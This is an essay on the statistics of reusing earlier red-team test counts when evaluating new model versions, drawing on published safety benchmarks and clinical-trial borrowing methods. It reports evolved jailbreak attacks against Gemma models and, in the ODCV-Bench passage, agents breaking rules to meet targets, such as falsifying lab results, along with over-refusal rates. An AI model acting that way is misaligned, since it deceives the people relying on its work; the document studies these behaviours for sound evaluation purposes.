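Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. An automated search evolved new attacks against each model and kept the best one for each combination of strategy, text encoding and harm category. Of the attacks evolved against Gemma 3, 33.7% drew a harmful response, compared with 19.0% for Gemma 2 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. These rates are for an attacker who adapts to each model, so the prompts differed between models.

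Mitra also sent all four models the same 400 prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The harmful-response rates were 5.2%, 5.2%, 11.3% and 4.6%. If the prompts are treated as independent, the rise from 5.2% for Gemma 2 to 11.3% for Gemma 3 is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Grading errors are a bigger worry. A small language model graded the responses, and in an audit a larger one confirmed only 34 of 46 harmful labels. The two models' agreement on harm was κ = 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is partly because Mitra audited responses with high harm scores, so the sample contained few harmless ones. If the small model's mistakes depend on how each Gemma version writes, some of the measured change comes from grading errors.

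When Mitra replayed attacks that had been evolved against one model generation on the others, only 1.4% to 7.9% drew a harmful response. Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 had the same harmful-response rate on the fixed prompts but different weaknesses, since attacks tailored to one seldom worked on the other.

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) compared nine pairs of older and newer models. Their benchmark, ODCV-Bench, has 40 simulated workplace tasks in which an AI agent can reach a target only by breaking a rule. In one, the agent must recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify, and it can edit the laboratory results of the others. Each task has two versions of the instructions, so there are up to 80 runs per model. A panel of four language models graded the runs.

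| Family | Older model | Newer model | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (11.3 to 34.8) |
| GPT | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (4.9 to 26.2) |
| Qwen, small | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to 21.2) |
| Kimi | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to 15.0) |
| Claude Opus | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| GLM | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to 9.3) |
| MiniMax | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to 1.8) |
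| Qwen, large | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to 9.6) |
| Gemini Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to 2.3) |

Misconduct fell in five model families and rose in four, but only the rises for Grok and GPT are clearly larger than sampling noise. The benchmark measures what agents do under pressure to meet a target, so it is indirect evidence about how models respond to harmful requests.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) measured how models responded to harmful requests. Professional red-teamers wrote 726 prompts, half of them with images, and people rated the responses. The share of successful attacks rose from 19% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5, and from 9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fell from 62% to 55% between two Pixtral models and from 39% to 34% between two Qwen models.

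The prompts were identical in both phases, but the raters may not have been equally strict. Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones. The paper gives two sets of first-phase results. GPT-4o's success rates are 4% for text and 7% with images in the main text, but 30% and 9% in the appendix, which is the source of the figures above. Using the lower main-text figures would make the rises for GPT and Claude larger.

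### Signs of stability within families

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open models and concluded that refusal and harmful compliance vary less within model families than across them. They compared generations of Llama and Qwen on ToxiGen, a set of statements, many of them hateful, about demographic groups. Harmful compliance stayed below 0.12% in every Llama generation they compared.

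A rate that close to zero has little room to move, so this is weak evidence of stability. Their tests for a difference between the two families were also inconclusive, with p-values of 0.07 for refusals of harmless prompts and 0.14 for harmful compliance. Refusals of harmless prompts varied even within Llama, from 6.6% for Llama 2 to 17.1% for Llama 3 and 8.6% for Llama 3.1.

On OR-Bench, another of the test sets, the harmful-compliance rates were higher and moved more. Three generations of Qwen models with about 7 billion parameters had rates of 4.30%, 0.33% and 0.16%. An analyst who added the first generation's counts to the second's would have started from a rate about 13 times the second's measured rate. Rates differed even more between families, with a DeepSeek model of similar size at 29.7%. A model's family therefore helps predict whether its rate will be high or low, but reusing an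 earlier version's counts assumes much more, namely that the rate has stayed the same.

In a much larger comparison, newer models were generally safer. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models the same 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. The correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.61. Violation rates fell steadily for Claude and GPT models and less steadily for Gemini and Qwen.

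This trend across 72 models from many developers doesn't guarantee an improvement with each update. The nine changes on ODCV-Bench average an increase of 1.3 points, so that test doesn't support assuming a decline. If rates did fall with every update, old counts would on average make a new model look worse than it is, which would err on the side of caution.

Nakao and Takemoto describe the Claude and Gemini families as relatively consistent. Violation rates for the seven Claude models averaged 13.5%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Sampling noise with 270 instructions would produce a standard deviation of only about 2.1 points. So even in this family, most of the variation is real, although some of it reflects differences in model size.

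### Harm categories that move apart

A small change in the overall rate can hide a large change in one category. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 gives a harmless rate of 94.67% on single harmful prompts sent through the API, compared with 96.34% for Opus 5. Most of the gap came from prompts about illegal substances. If the 16 harm categories had equal numbers of prompts, the harmless rate in that category must have been more than 13 points lower for Fable 5.1, while the rates in the other fifteen differed by less than a point on average.

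The harmful-response rate on the same test rose by about three quarters, from 3.1% for the direct predecessor, Fable 5, to 5.3% for the newer model. Other tests of the newer model showed no similar worsening. It did about as well as Mythos 5 in long conversations, and it refused malicious requests to coding and computer-use agents about as often as other recent Claude models. In the previous update to the mid-sized Claude model, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also turned down more harmless ones.

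Outside researchers' results by category differ even more. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, gave models 1,357 harmful texts and asked them to perform nine ordinary tasks with each, such as translating or summarizing it. OpenAI's moderation classifier labeled the responses. The rates in the table are the average number of harmful responses per text divided by nine.

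| Harm category | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-5.2 | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 18.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| Graphic violence | 40.1% | 71.3% | 36.2% | 17.3% |
| Threatening harassment | 7.5% | 50.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Self-harm | 21.3% | 20.6% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Sexual content | 41.1% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 1.2% |

Averaged over the nine tasks, the harmful-response rate rose from 21.7% for GPT-4 Turbo to 35.5% for GPT-5.2, but no single multiplier fits every category. The odds of a harmful response rose about nineteenfold for violence and fell by a third for sexual content. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, all five rates in the table fell. The rate for graphic violence roughly halved, while the rate for sexual content fell by more than 90%.

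These changes are unusually large, partly because OpenAI released several models between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2. Whether a faithful translation of a violent text counts as harmful is also debatable. Chu and colleagues also measured two smaller updates. The rate rose 2.3 points from one release of GPT-4 Turbo to the next, and 4.5 points from one release of GPT-3.5 Turbo to the next.

### The age of the test

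Old results can become less predictive even when the model stays the same. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested 19 open models on 12 sets of dated questions, such as classifying patents from different years, and used each model's accuracy on one year's questions to predict its accuracy on a later year's. The prediction error grew steadily with the gap between the years. Using only the latest year's score gave about a third less error than averaging the scores from all earlier years. With monthly scores, the reduction was about a fifth.

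The study tested a fixed model on data from different dates and measured capability rather than harm, so it provides no estimate of how much a new version differs from an old one. It is relevant to red-teaming because requests and attack methods also change over time, so an archive of old prompts may represent current use poorly.

The advantage of the latest score also depends on sample size. Most of the 12 datasets had tens of thousands of examples or more, so one year's score usually had little sampling noise. A red-team round of 40 tests has a lot of sampling noise, so an analyst who kept only the latest round would lose much more precision than Thomas and colleagues did.

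### Subtracting the sampling noise

To decide how far to trust earlier counts, an analyst needs the typical size of a real change between versions. The observed changes overstate it because they include sampling noise. Write D for the observed change in one pair of versions, δ for the real change and s for the standard error of D. Over repeated samples, the average of D² is δ² + s². With several pairs, the estimate is therefore

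τ² = average of D² − average of s².

The square root, τ, is the between-version spread, which is the typical size of a real change in either direction. If the estimate of τ² is negative, sampling noise alone could account for the observed changes, and the analyst sets τ to zero.

For ODCV-Bench, dividing the width of each 95% interval by 3.92 gives s. The average of D² over the nine pairs is 113.6 squared percentage points. Noise, measured by the average of s², accounts for 41.6 of that, or more than a third. The remaining 72 is τ², so τ is 8.5 points.

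This estimate depends heavily on two families, Grok and GPT. τ falls to 4.5 points without Grok and to zero without either. With all nine pairs, a 95% interval for τ runs from about 3.5 to 18 points, assuming real changes follow a normal distribution centered on zero.

A spread in percentage points can't be applied to a category with a much lower rate, because a category at 3% can't fall by 8.5 points. Analysts therefore usually work with the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. A given change in log-odds multiplies the odds by the same factor at any starting rate. The table shows both versions of the calculation for the three tests.

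| Fixed test | Version changes | Spread before subtracting noise | Spread after | Typical factor in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODCV-Bench | 9 | 10.7 points | 8.5 points | 1.7 |
| Multimodal prompts | 4 | 7.7 points | 7.4 points | 1.7 |
| Gemma, 400 prompts | 3 | 5.2 points | 4.9 points | 2.0 |

The factor for ODCV-Bench excludes Claude Opus because the newer model had no violations, so its odds are zero. For the other two tests, s is calculated as if the two versions' results were independent. If both versions tend to fail on the same prompts, s overstates the noise and τ is slightly too small. A change in the graders' strictness would make τ too large.

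### One harm category at a time

The same calculation works for a single harm category if the developer has tested several versions on the same prompts. For each version, with x harmful responses in n tests, the log-odds are

L = ln( (x + ½) / (n − x + ½) ),

and the sampling variance of L is approximately 1/(x + ½) + 1/(n − x + ½). The added halves keep both formulas finite when x is zero. For each version change, D is the difference between the two values of L, and s² is the sum of their variances.

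Suppose the running example's category was tested 400 times on each of four successive versions, giving 16, 9, 20 and 12 harmful responses, with the last result being the earlier round. The changes in log-odds are −0.57, +0.80 and −0.52, so the average of D² is 0.41. The average of s² is 0.15. Subtracting gives a τ² of 0.25, so τ is 0.50, which corresponds to a factor of e^0.50, or about 1.7, in the odds. The rates ranged from 2.3% to 5.0%, and sampling noise accounts for nearly 40% of the average squared change.

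Three version changes are too few for a reliable estimate of τ. Even with no sampling noise and normally distributed changes, its 95% interval would run from 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. With 20 changes, it would still run from 0.8 to 1.4 times the estimate.

Published results include far fewer than 20 version changes for any one category. The three tests in the table cover 16 version changes, but these are changes in totals over all prompts. Chu and colleagues report results by category, but leaving aside the older GPT-3.5, they allow only two comparisons between generations of a model family (GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-5.2, and Llama 2 with Llama 3). Mitra also reports results by category, but the attacks differ from model to model.

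The spread is harder to estimate for small categories. With 45 prompts per version and a rate near 5%, the standard error of a change is 4.6 points, which is larger than most plausible changes. The subtraction will then often give zero by chance, and an analyst who took that literally would treat the versions as identical. Estimating one spread from many categories together reduces the problem, but it assumes that rates in all of them are equally changeable, and the results for violence and self-harm suggest they are not. A developer with a long archive of its own tests can estimate the spread much better than anyone relying on published ones.

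### Carrying counts across a version change

In the running example, the earlier round had a harmful-response rate of 3%. If a version change typically multiplies or divides the odds by 1.7 to 2, the new rate will usually be between about 1.5% and 6%. A true rise to 10% would multiply the odds by 3.6, which is two to two and a half times the typical change in log-odds. Such a rise would be unusual but well within the range of changes researchers have observed.

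This is too much variation for full pooling. A rise from 3% to 5% is an ordinary version change by this measure, and it reduced the pooled interval's coverage to 54%. Pooling would still lower the average error with 40 new tests, but not with 400.

Discarding the earlier counts isn't justified either. Four harmful responses in 40 tests leave a standard error of about 0.53 in the log-odds, and a typical version change, at 0.5 to 0.7, adds about as much uncertainty. The earlier round is therefore still informative about the new model, but far less than ten times as informative as the new round, which is the weight the raw counts would give it. Evaluators can use the estimated spread of version changes to decide how much to discount the earlier counts.

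The weight given to earlier counts should also depend on what the developer changed. The two small updates that Chu and colleagues measured moved the rate by 2.3 and 4.5 points, compared with nearly 14 points between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2, so earlier counts should get more weight after a minor update. If the developer has retrained the model's behavior in one harm category, the spread estimated from past updates is probably too small for that category, and its old counts should get little weight even if the overall rate has barely moved.

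## Discounting earlier counts by a fixed factor

An analyst who wants the earlier round to count for something, but not at full weight, can multiply its counts by a number between 0 and 1 before adding them. Statisticians call the resulting prior a power prior. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, defined it by raising the likelihood of the old data to a power a:

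prior for the new round ∝ starting prior × (likelihood of the old counts)^a.

The power a is the discount, and a = 1 gives full pooling.

In the running example, the old likelihood is θ₁^388 × θ₂^8 × θ₃^4. Raising it to the power a multiplies each exponent by a, so the posterior after the new round is

Dir(start + a × old counts + new counts).

With a discount of 0.15, the old counts of 388, 8 and 4 become 58.2, 1.2 and 0.6, and the posterior is Dir(94.7, 3.7, 3.1). The discounted counts still give a harmful-response rate of 3%, but they are equivalent to 60 tests instead of 400. The discount does not apply to the starting prior.

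| Discount | Old tests count as | Mean harmful-response rate | 95% credible interval | Probability that the rate is above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12.0% | 4.1% to 23.4% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 7.6% | 2.9% to 14.2% | 81% |
| 0.15 | 60 | 6.7% | 2.7% to 12.3% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 4.6% | 2.3% to 7.5% | 34% |
| 1 | 400 | 3.9% | 2.3% to 5.8% | 11% |

A developer who requires that the model's harmful-response rate is probably below 5% would release it if the discount is above about one third and hold it back otherwise. The choice of discount can therefore determine whether the model is released, so it needs a better basis than intuition.

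### Why clinical trials borrow at a discount

Medical researchers often have a small new trial and a large old one. Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho (2026) point out in *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* that it is hard to recruit enough patients for trials in children or in people with rare diseases. Ibrahim and Chen note that new cancer and AIDS trials often use treatments that differ only slightly from earlier ones.

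Rare outcomes are another reason to borrow from earlier data. Ibrahim and Chen describe an experiment in which 4 of 50 animals exposed to a chemical develop a tumor, compared with none of 50 unexposed animals. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.12, which is inconclusive. But if past experiments show that unexposed animals almost never develop this tumor, the four cases are much stronger evidence that the chemical causes it.

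In the same researchers' AIDS example, the conclusion about the drug AZT depended on the discount. The earlier trial had 823 patients and the new one had 183. *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models* (Chen and Ibrahim, 2006) estimates the drug's effect on progression to AIDS or death with three different weights on the earlier trial. With no weight, the estimated effect was close to zero and very uncertain. At a weight of 0.415, the estimate favored the drug, but its 95% interval just included zero. The interval excluded zero only at full weight. Even at 0.415, the earlier trial counted as about 342 patients, nearly twice the number in the new trial.

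### The most an old round can be worth

The statistician Stuart Pocock popularized combining control patients from earlier trials with those from a new trial, according to *Summarising salient information on historical controls*. In 1976 he proposed treating the difference between the old and new control groups as a random bias. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* explains that this bias has a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance the analyst sets in advance.

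The same idea puts a ceiling on the value of old red-team results. Let p be the new harmful-response rate, and suppose that the drift between rounds has mean zero and standard deviation τ. As a guide to the new rate, an old round of N tests has two sources of error. Its sampling variance is about p(1 − p)/(N + 1), and the drift adds τ². The total is

V = τ² + p(1 − p)/(N + 1).

A beta prior with mean p and A pseudo-counts in total has variance p(1 − p)/(A + 1). Setting this equal to V gives the number of pseudo-counts that the old round is worth:

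A = p(1 − p)/V − 1.

As N grows, the sampling variance disappears but the drift remains, so A can never exceed

p(1 − p)/τ² − 1.

For a rate of 3% and a τ of 2 percentage points, the ceiling is 0.0291/0.0004 − 1, or about 72. The 400 old tests in the running example count as about 61 tests, a discount factor of 0.15.

| Earlier tests | Worth if τ is 1 point | Discount | Worth if τ is 2 points | Discount |
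|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 | 0.87 | 25 | 0.63 |
| 400 | 168 | 0.42 | 61 | 0.15 |
| 4,000 | 270 | 0.07 | 70 | 0.02 |
| Unlimited | 290 | – | 72 | – |

When τ is 2 points, having ten times as many old tests adds only nine pseudo-counts. Halving τ helps far more because it roughly quadruples the ceiling. A developer with a large archive gains more from keeping its prompts, grader and settings constant than from running more tests per round.

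At a rate of 3%, the typical version change alters the odds by a factor of 1.7 to 2, which moves the rate by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points. For 400 old tests, that drift gives a discount factor between 0.23 and 0.15.

Chen and Ibrahim derived nearly the same discount by asking when a power prior and a hierarchical model give identical answers. For normally distributed data, their result is

a = 1 / (1 + 2τ²N/σ²),

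where σ² is the variance of a single old observation. Their τ measures how far each study's mean lies from a common average, so two studies differ with variance 2τ². Replacing 2τ² with the drift variance used here, and σ² with p(1 − p), again gives 0.15 for the running example. They consider it desirable that the discount falls as N rises, since old data should not dominate just because there are a lot of them.

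The discount factor depends on N, so the analyst has to correct for repeated prompts before calculating it. If repetition reduces the 400 tests to about 73 independent ones, the discount factor is 0.49 and they contribute 36 pseudo-counts. Applying 0.15 to the corrected count would leave only 11 pseudo-counts and discard most of the usable information.

The right discount makes the interval much more reliable. If the true rate rises from 3% to 5%, a discount of 0.15 raises coverage from 54% under full pooling to above 99%, while the root mean squared error stays about the same, at 1.9 points. If the rate rises to 10%, a much larger drift than τ allows for, coverage falls to about 80%, compared with almost zero under full pooling.

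### Judging a discount by the decisions it changes

Estimates of τ are rough, so it helps to check how a discount affects the final decision. *Hi3+3* (Duan, Wang and Ji, 2020) does this for trials that search for the highest safe dose of a drug. It multiplies the old counts at each dose by a separate factor, set as large as possible within three limits. First, borrowing may lead to a riskier decision in only a small share of possible results, such as 10%. Second, the old data may count as no more than a fixed number of patients, such as nine. Third, the old data alone must not rule out a dose that the new trial is meant to test.

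A developer can similarly check the rule of releasing a model if its rate is probably below 5%. The table uses the old counts from the running example and a new round of 40 tests.

| Discount | Most harmful responses that still pass | Chance of passing if the true rate is 3% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 66% | 8% |
| 0.15 | 2 | 88% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 5 | over 99% | 79% |
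| 1 | 9 | over 99% | 99% |

If the earlier counts kept their full weight, the model would pass even with nine harmful responses in 40 new tests (22.5%). The new round could hardly ever stop a release, so there would be little point in running it. A discount of 0.15 makes it considerably easier for a model with a 3% harmful-response rate to pass, but it also lets more models with a 10% rate pass. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm category. For a category such as child safety, a developer might reasonably prefer to run more new tests.

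### Several earlier rounds

With several earlier rounds, the analyst can give each its own discount and add up the results:

Dir(start + a₁ × round 1 + a₂ × round 2 + … + new counts).

This is useful when one round used an old grader or a very different model. But calculating each discount separately overstates what the rounds are worth together. Suppose the rate moves by a random amount at every version change, with a τ of 2 points, and the developer has 400 tests on each of the last four versions. Taken separately, the four rounds are worth about 61, 32, 22 and 16 pseudo-counts, from newest to oldest. Their sum, 131, is well above the ceiling of 72 because all four rounds share the error from the latest version change, which separates them from the new model.

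The remedy is to discount the accumulated total at every version change. Before each new round, the analyst multiplies everything carried forward by a factor λ, then adds the new counts. A round from k updates ago then has a weight of λ^k, and the weights sum to at most

1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ).

The memory lasts 1/(1 − λ) rounds of equal size, including the current one. A λ of 0.5 gives two rounds, and a λ of 0.9 gives ten. For rounds of 40 tests at a 3% rate, with a τ of 2 percentage points, repeating the ceiling calculation at each update gives a λ of about 0.48. The total then settles at about 77 tests, 37 of them borrowed. For the four rounds of 400 tests, the same calculation gives 62 borrowed pseudo-counts, one more than the latest round provides alone.

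Repeated discounting also responds much faster to a lasting change. If the rate rises from 3% to 10% and stays there, the pooled rate reaches 9% in five rounds of 40 with a λ of 0.5, compared with 60 rounds under full pooling.

A constant λ works badly when rounds differ greatly in size. After a round of 400, a λ of 0.5 carries forward 200 tests, almost three times the ceiling. The analyst should recalculate λ from the accumulated total at each update, or cap the number of tests carried forward.

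Older rounds are more useful if rates vary around a stable average instead of drifting away from it. For that case, Chen and Ibrahim's formula for several old data sets implies that an unlimited number of old rounds can be worth at most twice as much as a single very large one. Even then, old rounds cannot replace a reasonable number of new tests.

Discounting earlier counts only once can still give them too much weight. For example, an analyst might reduce 400 old tests to the equivalent of 60, add 40 new ones, and then carry the total of 100 forward at full weight through ten more rounds of 40. The final posterior would then rest on the equivalent of 500 tests, of which 460 come from earlier rounds, more than six times the ceiling.

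Worse errors arise if the analyst saves each pooled posterior as though it were that round's own result. If one round of 400 tests is followed by three of 40, and the analyst adds the whole archive to each new round, the saved totals are 400, 440, 880 and 1,760. The developer has run only 520 tests, but the final total counts the first round four times. The starting prior can also build up. Adding one half per outcome at each of ten updates puts ten imaginary harmful responses into the total. The archive should therefore store each round's raw counts separately, and the analyst should rebuild the posterior from them.

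### Errors that a discount leaves in place

Discounting reduces the old round's weight but does not change its rate. With N old tests discounted by a factor a, n new tests and a drift of d between rounds, the pooled rate has a bias of aNd/(n + aN). In the running example, a factor of 0.15 reduces the bias only from 91% of the drift to 60%.

This matters most when old results tend to err in one direction, because the ceiling calculation assumes that drift averages zero. *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials* found that, across 48 comparisons in childhood cancer, 73% of control groups did better than the trials' planners had anticipated, by 3.8% on average. Old data would therefore tend to make new treatments look better than they are. Adding 3.8% to every old result would not have fixed the problem, because the gap varied widely and sometimes exceeded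 10% in either direction.

Red-team archives can be similarly biased, for instance when they consist of retired tests that had become too easy. Rerunning the old model on the new test can correct this bias, and discounting can then account for the remaining uncertainty.

A single discount factor for all harm categories is also hard to defend. Suppose the odds typically double or halve between versions in two categories, one with a rate of 3% and the other with a rate of 0.3%. For 400 old tests, the appropriate discount factors are 0.15 and 0.63, respectively. The lower rate changes by only about 0.2 percentage points, so old tests remain a better guide to it. Categories also differ in how much their odds change, which is another reason to set each factor separately.

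*The Scale Transformed Power Prior for Use with Historical Data* (Nifong, Psioda and Ibrahim, 2021) notes that the power prior also assumes the old and new data are of the same type. If the earlier grader recorded only "harmful" or "refused", the discounted counts can help estimate the harmful-response rate but not the split between partly and fully harmful responses.

### What US drug regulators ask of borrowed data

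Drug companies also have an interest in making old results count. In its nonbinding draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration explains why it often expects a discount. If a company added adult results to a children's trial at full weight, the adult data alone would already meet the usual criteria for success and would often outweigh the children's results, whatever those were. Full pooling has the same effect in the running example, where nine harmful responses in 40 would not prevent a release.

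The guidance recommends that companies do the following:

- justify the borrowing, including why a trial without it isn't feasible, and show that the old data are relevant, considering their age and any differences in patients or measurement
- fix the rules for selecting sources and the method of discounting in advance, and explain why they excluded any source
- state how many patients the prior is worth, and simulate what happens if the old and new data conflict
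- report the results under other degrees of borrowing.

All of this carries over to red-teaming. Fixing the discount in advance matters especially, because a developer who has seen the new counts could choose any value above one third and report that the rate is probably below 5%. FDA suggests that companies may benefit from settling the borrowing method before they know even the old trials' results. A developer can do this by adopting a formula for the discount at the start of a series of evaluations. Reporting the estimate at discounts of 0 and 1 as well would let readers see how much of it comes from the archive. *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* follows this practice with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. (It calls a weight of 0 a "100% discount", so a report should always state the factor itself.)

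The FDA advises against measuring the amount of borrowing by the false-positive rate, partly because that rate assumes the drug has no effect, while the prior assumes it has one. A red team should still calculate how often an unsafe model would pass, since preventing that is the purpose of the test.

FDA also notes that a fixed discount may perform worse than methods that reduce borrowing when the old and new data disagree. Suppose 20 of the 40 new responses were harmful. The new round alone would give a mean rate of 51%, but with a discount of 0.15 the mean would be 22%, because the old round would still count as 60 tests even though the new results show it is no longer a useful guide.

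## Letting the new data set the discount

Dynamic borrowing methods give old counts more weight when the rounds agree and less when they conflict. They handle large conflicts well, but with 40 tests and a rare outcome, they can barely distinguish a rate of 3% from one of 10%.

### A probability distribution for the discount

With the normalized power prior, the analyst treats the discount a as unknown and gives it a prior on the range from 0 to 1, usually a beta distribution. The analyst then updates the discount together with the outcome probabilities.

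Write αₖ for the starting pseudo-counts, zₖ for the old counts and xₖ for the new ones, with totals A, N and n. For any given a, the analyst divides the power prior by its integral, the normalizing constant, to make it a proper probability distribution. For Dirichlet counts the constant has a closed form, where ∏ means the product over the outcomes:

C(a) = Γ(A) / ∏ Γ(αₖ) × ∏ Γ(αₖ + azₖ) / Γ(A + aN).

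The posterior for the discount is then proportional to

prior for a × Γ(A + aN) / Γ(A + aN + n) × ∏ Γ(αₖ + azₖ + xₖ) / Γ(αₖ + azₖ).

Up to a constant factor, the terms after the prior are the Dirichlet-multinomial probability of the new counts, given the old counts discounted by a. Updating therefore shifts weight toward discounts that make the new counts more probable.

If we count partly and fully harmful responses in the running example as one outcome, the new result of 4 harmful responses in 40 has a probability of 3.5% when the old counts enter at full weight, 10% at a discount of 0.05, and 1.3% when the old counts are ignored. The last figure is low because the starting prior alone has a mean harmful-response rate of two thirds, far above the rate in the new round.

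The table gives the results for a uniform prior on the discount, which has a mean of 0.50.

| Harmful responses in 40 | Mean discount after the update | Mean harmful-response rate | Mean rate from the new round alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 5.7% | 12.0% |
| 8 | 0.09 | 15% | 21.7% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 47% | 50.6% |

The method gives the old round almost no weight when the new round produces 20 harmful responses. When the new round produces four, the old round keeps most of its starting weight, even though the observed rate has more than tripled.

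### What goes wrong without the constant

Early versions of the method left out C(a). In an ordinary Bayesian update, a constant factor in the likelihood cancels when the analyst normalizes the posterior. Here the analyst raises the old likelihood to the power a, so a constant c becomes cᵃ, which doesn't cancel because it depends on a.

Macrì Demartino, Egidi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Eliciting prior information from clinical trials via calibrated Bayes factor* that, without the normalizing constant, the discount can depend on whether the analyst writes the likelihood for the raw data or for a summary of them. In the old round, the likelihood of the 400 individual responses is θ¹²(1 − θ)³⁸⁸, where θ is the harmful-response rate. The likelihood of the total, 12 harmful responses in 400, is the same expression times the number of ways to choose 12 responses from 400. Both contain the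 same information about θ, but without the constant the first gives a mean discount of 0.014 and the second gives 0.14. With the constant, both give 0.41.

Chen and colleagues add that leaving out C(a) makes the prior for the discount depend on the old data, so a prior that looks uniform may be strongly informative. Software for more complicated models has to estimate C(a) numerically, but an analyst with Dirichlet counts has no reason to omit it.

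### Why agreement hardly raises the discount

Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2023) showed in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* that the discount does not approach 1 as evidence of agreement accumulates. If its prior is Beta(p, q), the closest its posterior can get to 1 is about Beta(p + ½, q), even with identical observed rates and unlimited data. A uniform prior therefore leads at best to a Beta(1.5, 1) posterior, with a mean of 0.60.

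Their example comes from two trials of the antibiotic fidaxomicin. The observed rates were 193 in 270 and 214 in 302, or 71.5% and 70.9%. The posterior for the discount hardly differed from its uniform prior, and it was close to the best the method could produce with samples of those sizes.

The reason is that the discount describes how much rounds differ from one another, and the analyst has only two rounds. Pawel and colleagues point out that the unit of information here is the data set. Running more tests in each round makes the two estimated rates more precise, but the analyst still has only one difference between rounds.

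In *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) proved the companion result that the discount goes to 0 if the two observed rates differ by any fixed amount and both rounds grow in proportion. They also showed that when the rates match exactly, the discount's distribution is the prior for a multiplied by √(ra / (ra + 1)) and rescaled, where r = N/n. For a uniform prior and an old round ten times the size of the new one, as in the running example, the mean discount is 0.53.

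Forty tests are too few to approach the limits that both results describe. Agreement between the old and new data can raise the mean discount from 0.50 to about 0.54, and four harmful responses lower it only to 0.41. Even unlimited new tests would not always determine the discount precisely. If the new rate were known to be 5.6%, about three standard errors above the old estimate, the posterior for the discount would have only a modest peak near 0.1.

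The second result means that in a very large round, even a difference too small to matter would push the discount toward zero. This does little harm, because the old counts add little to a round that large.

Some analysts choose the single discount that makes the new counts most probable, instead of averaging over possible discounts. This allows full pooling, but the result can change sharply with only a few more harmful responses. With one harmful response in 40, the best discount is 1. With four in 40, it is about 0.04, even though the new counts are only three times as probable at that value as at 1.

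Others choose the prior for the discount more carefully. Shen and colleagues ask the analyst to name the largest tolerable difference between the data sets, then find the beta prior that best combines strong borrowing when the data sets agree perfectly with weak borrowing when they differ by that amount. Macrì Demartino and colleagues compare candidate priors on simulated new data. Both procedures make the choice of prior easier to defend, but the analyst still has only two rounds of tests.

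### Mixing history with a vague prior

The robust mixture prior, which Schmidli and colleagues proposed for clinical trials in 2014, starts from two explanations of the new round. Either the old results still apply, or they are irrelevant. The analyst writes a prior for each case and assigns a weight w to the first:

w × history + (1 − w) × vague prior.

Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025) write in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* that a similar mixture had already appeared in 1997 in work on testing car electronics.

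After the new round, the analyst updates each part with the new counts as usual, and then updates the weight. If H is the probability that the history part gave to the new counts, and V is the probability that the vague part gave them, the new weight on history is

wH / ( wH + (1 − w)V ).

In the running example, the history part is Beta(13, 388.5), the old round's posterior for the harmful-response rate. It gives 4 harmful responses in 40 tests a probability of 0.035. A uniform prior gives every count from 0 to 40 the same probability, 1/41, or about 0.024. If the two parts start with equal weight, the weight on the history part therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.024), or about 0.59. The analyst becomes more confident that the old round still applies, even though the new rate is more than three times the old one.

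The weight on history falls quickly as the number of harmful responses rises, from 0.80 after three to 0.29 after five and 0.09 after six.

With four harmful responses, the posterior puts 59% weight on Beta(17, 424.5) and 41% on Beta(5, 37). Its mean is 7.2% and its 95% credible interval runs from 2.4% to 20%. The probability that the rate is above 5% is 46%, just low enough for a release under the earlier rule.

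The posterior also has two peaks, a tall one near 3.6% and a low one near 10%, and the mean falls in the dip between them. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, 2024) treats strong double peaks as a sign of a conflict that the method has not resolved, and warns that the usual summaries can then mislead. The dip here is shallow, but a reader given only the mean would not learn that the two explanations imply rates of about 4% and 12%.

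### A vague prior is a weak rival

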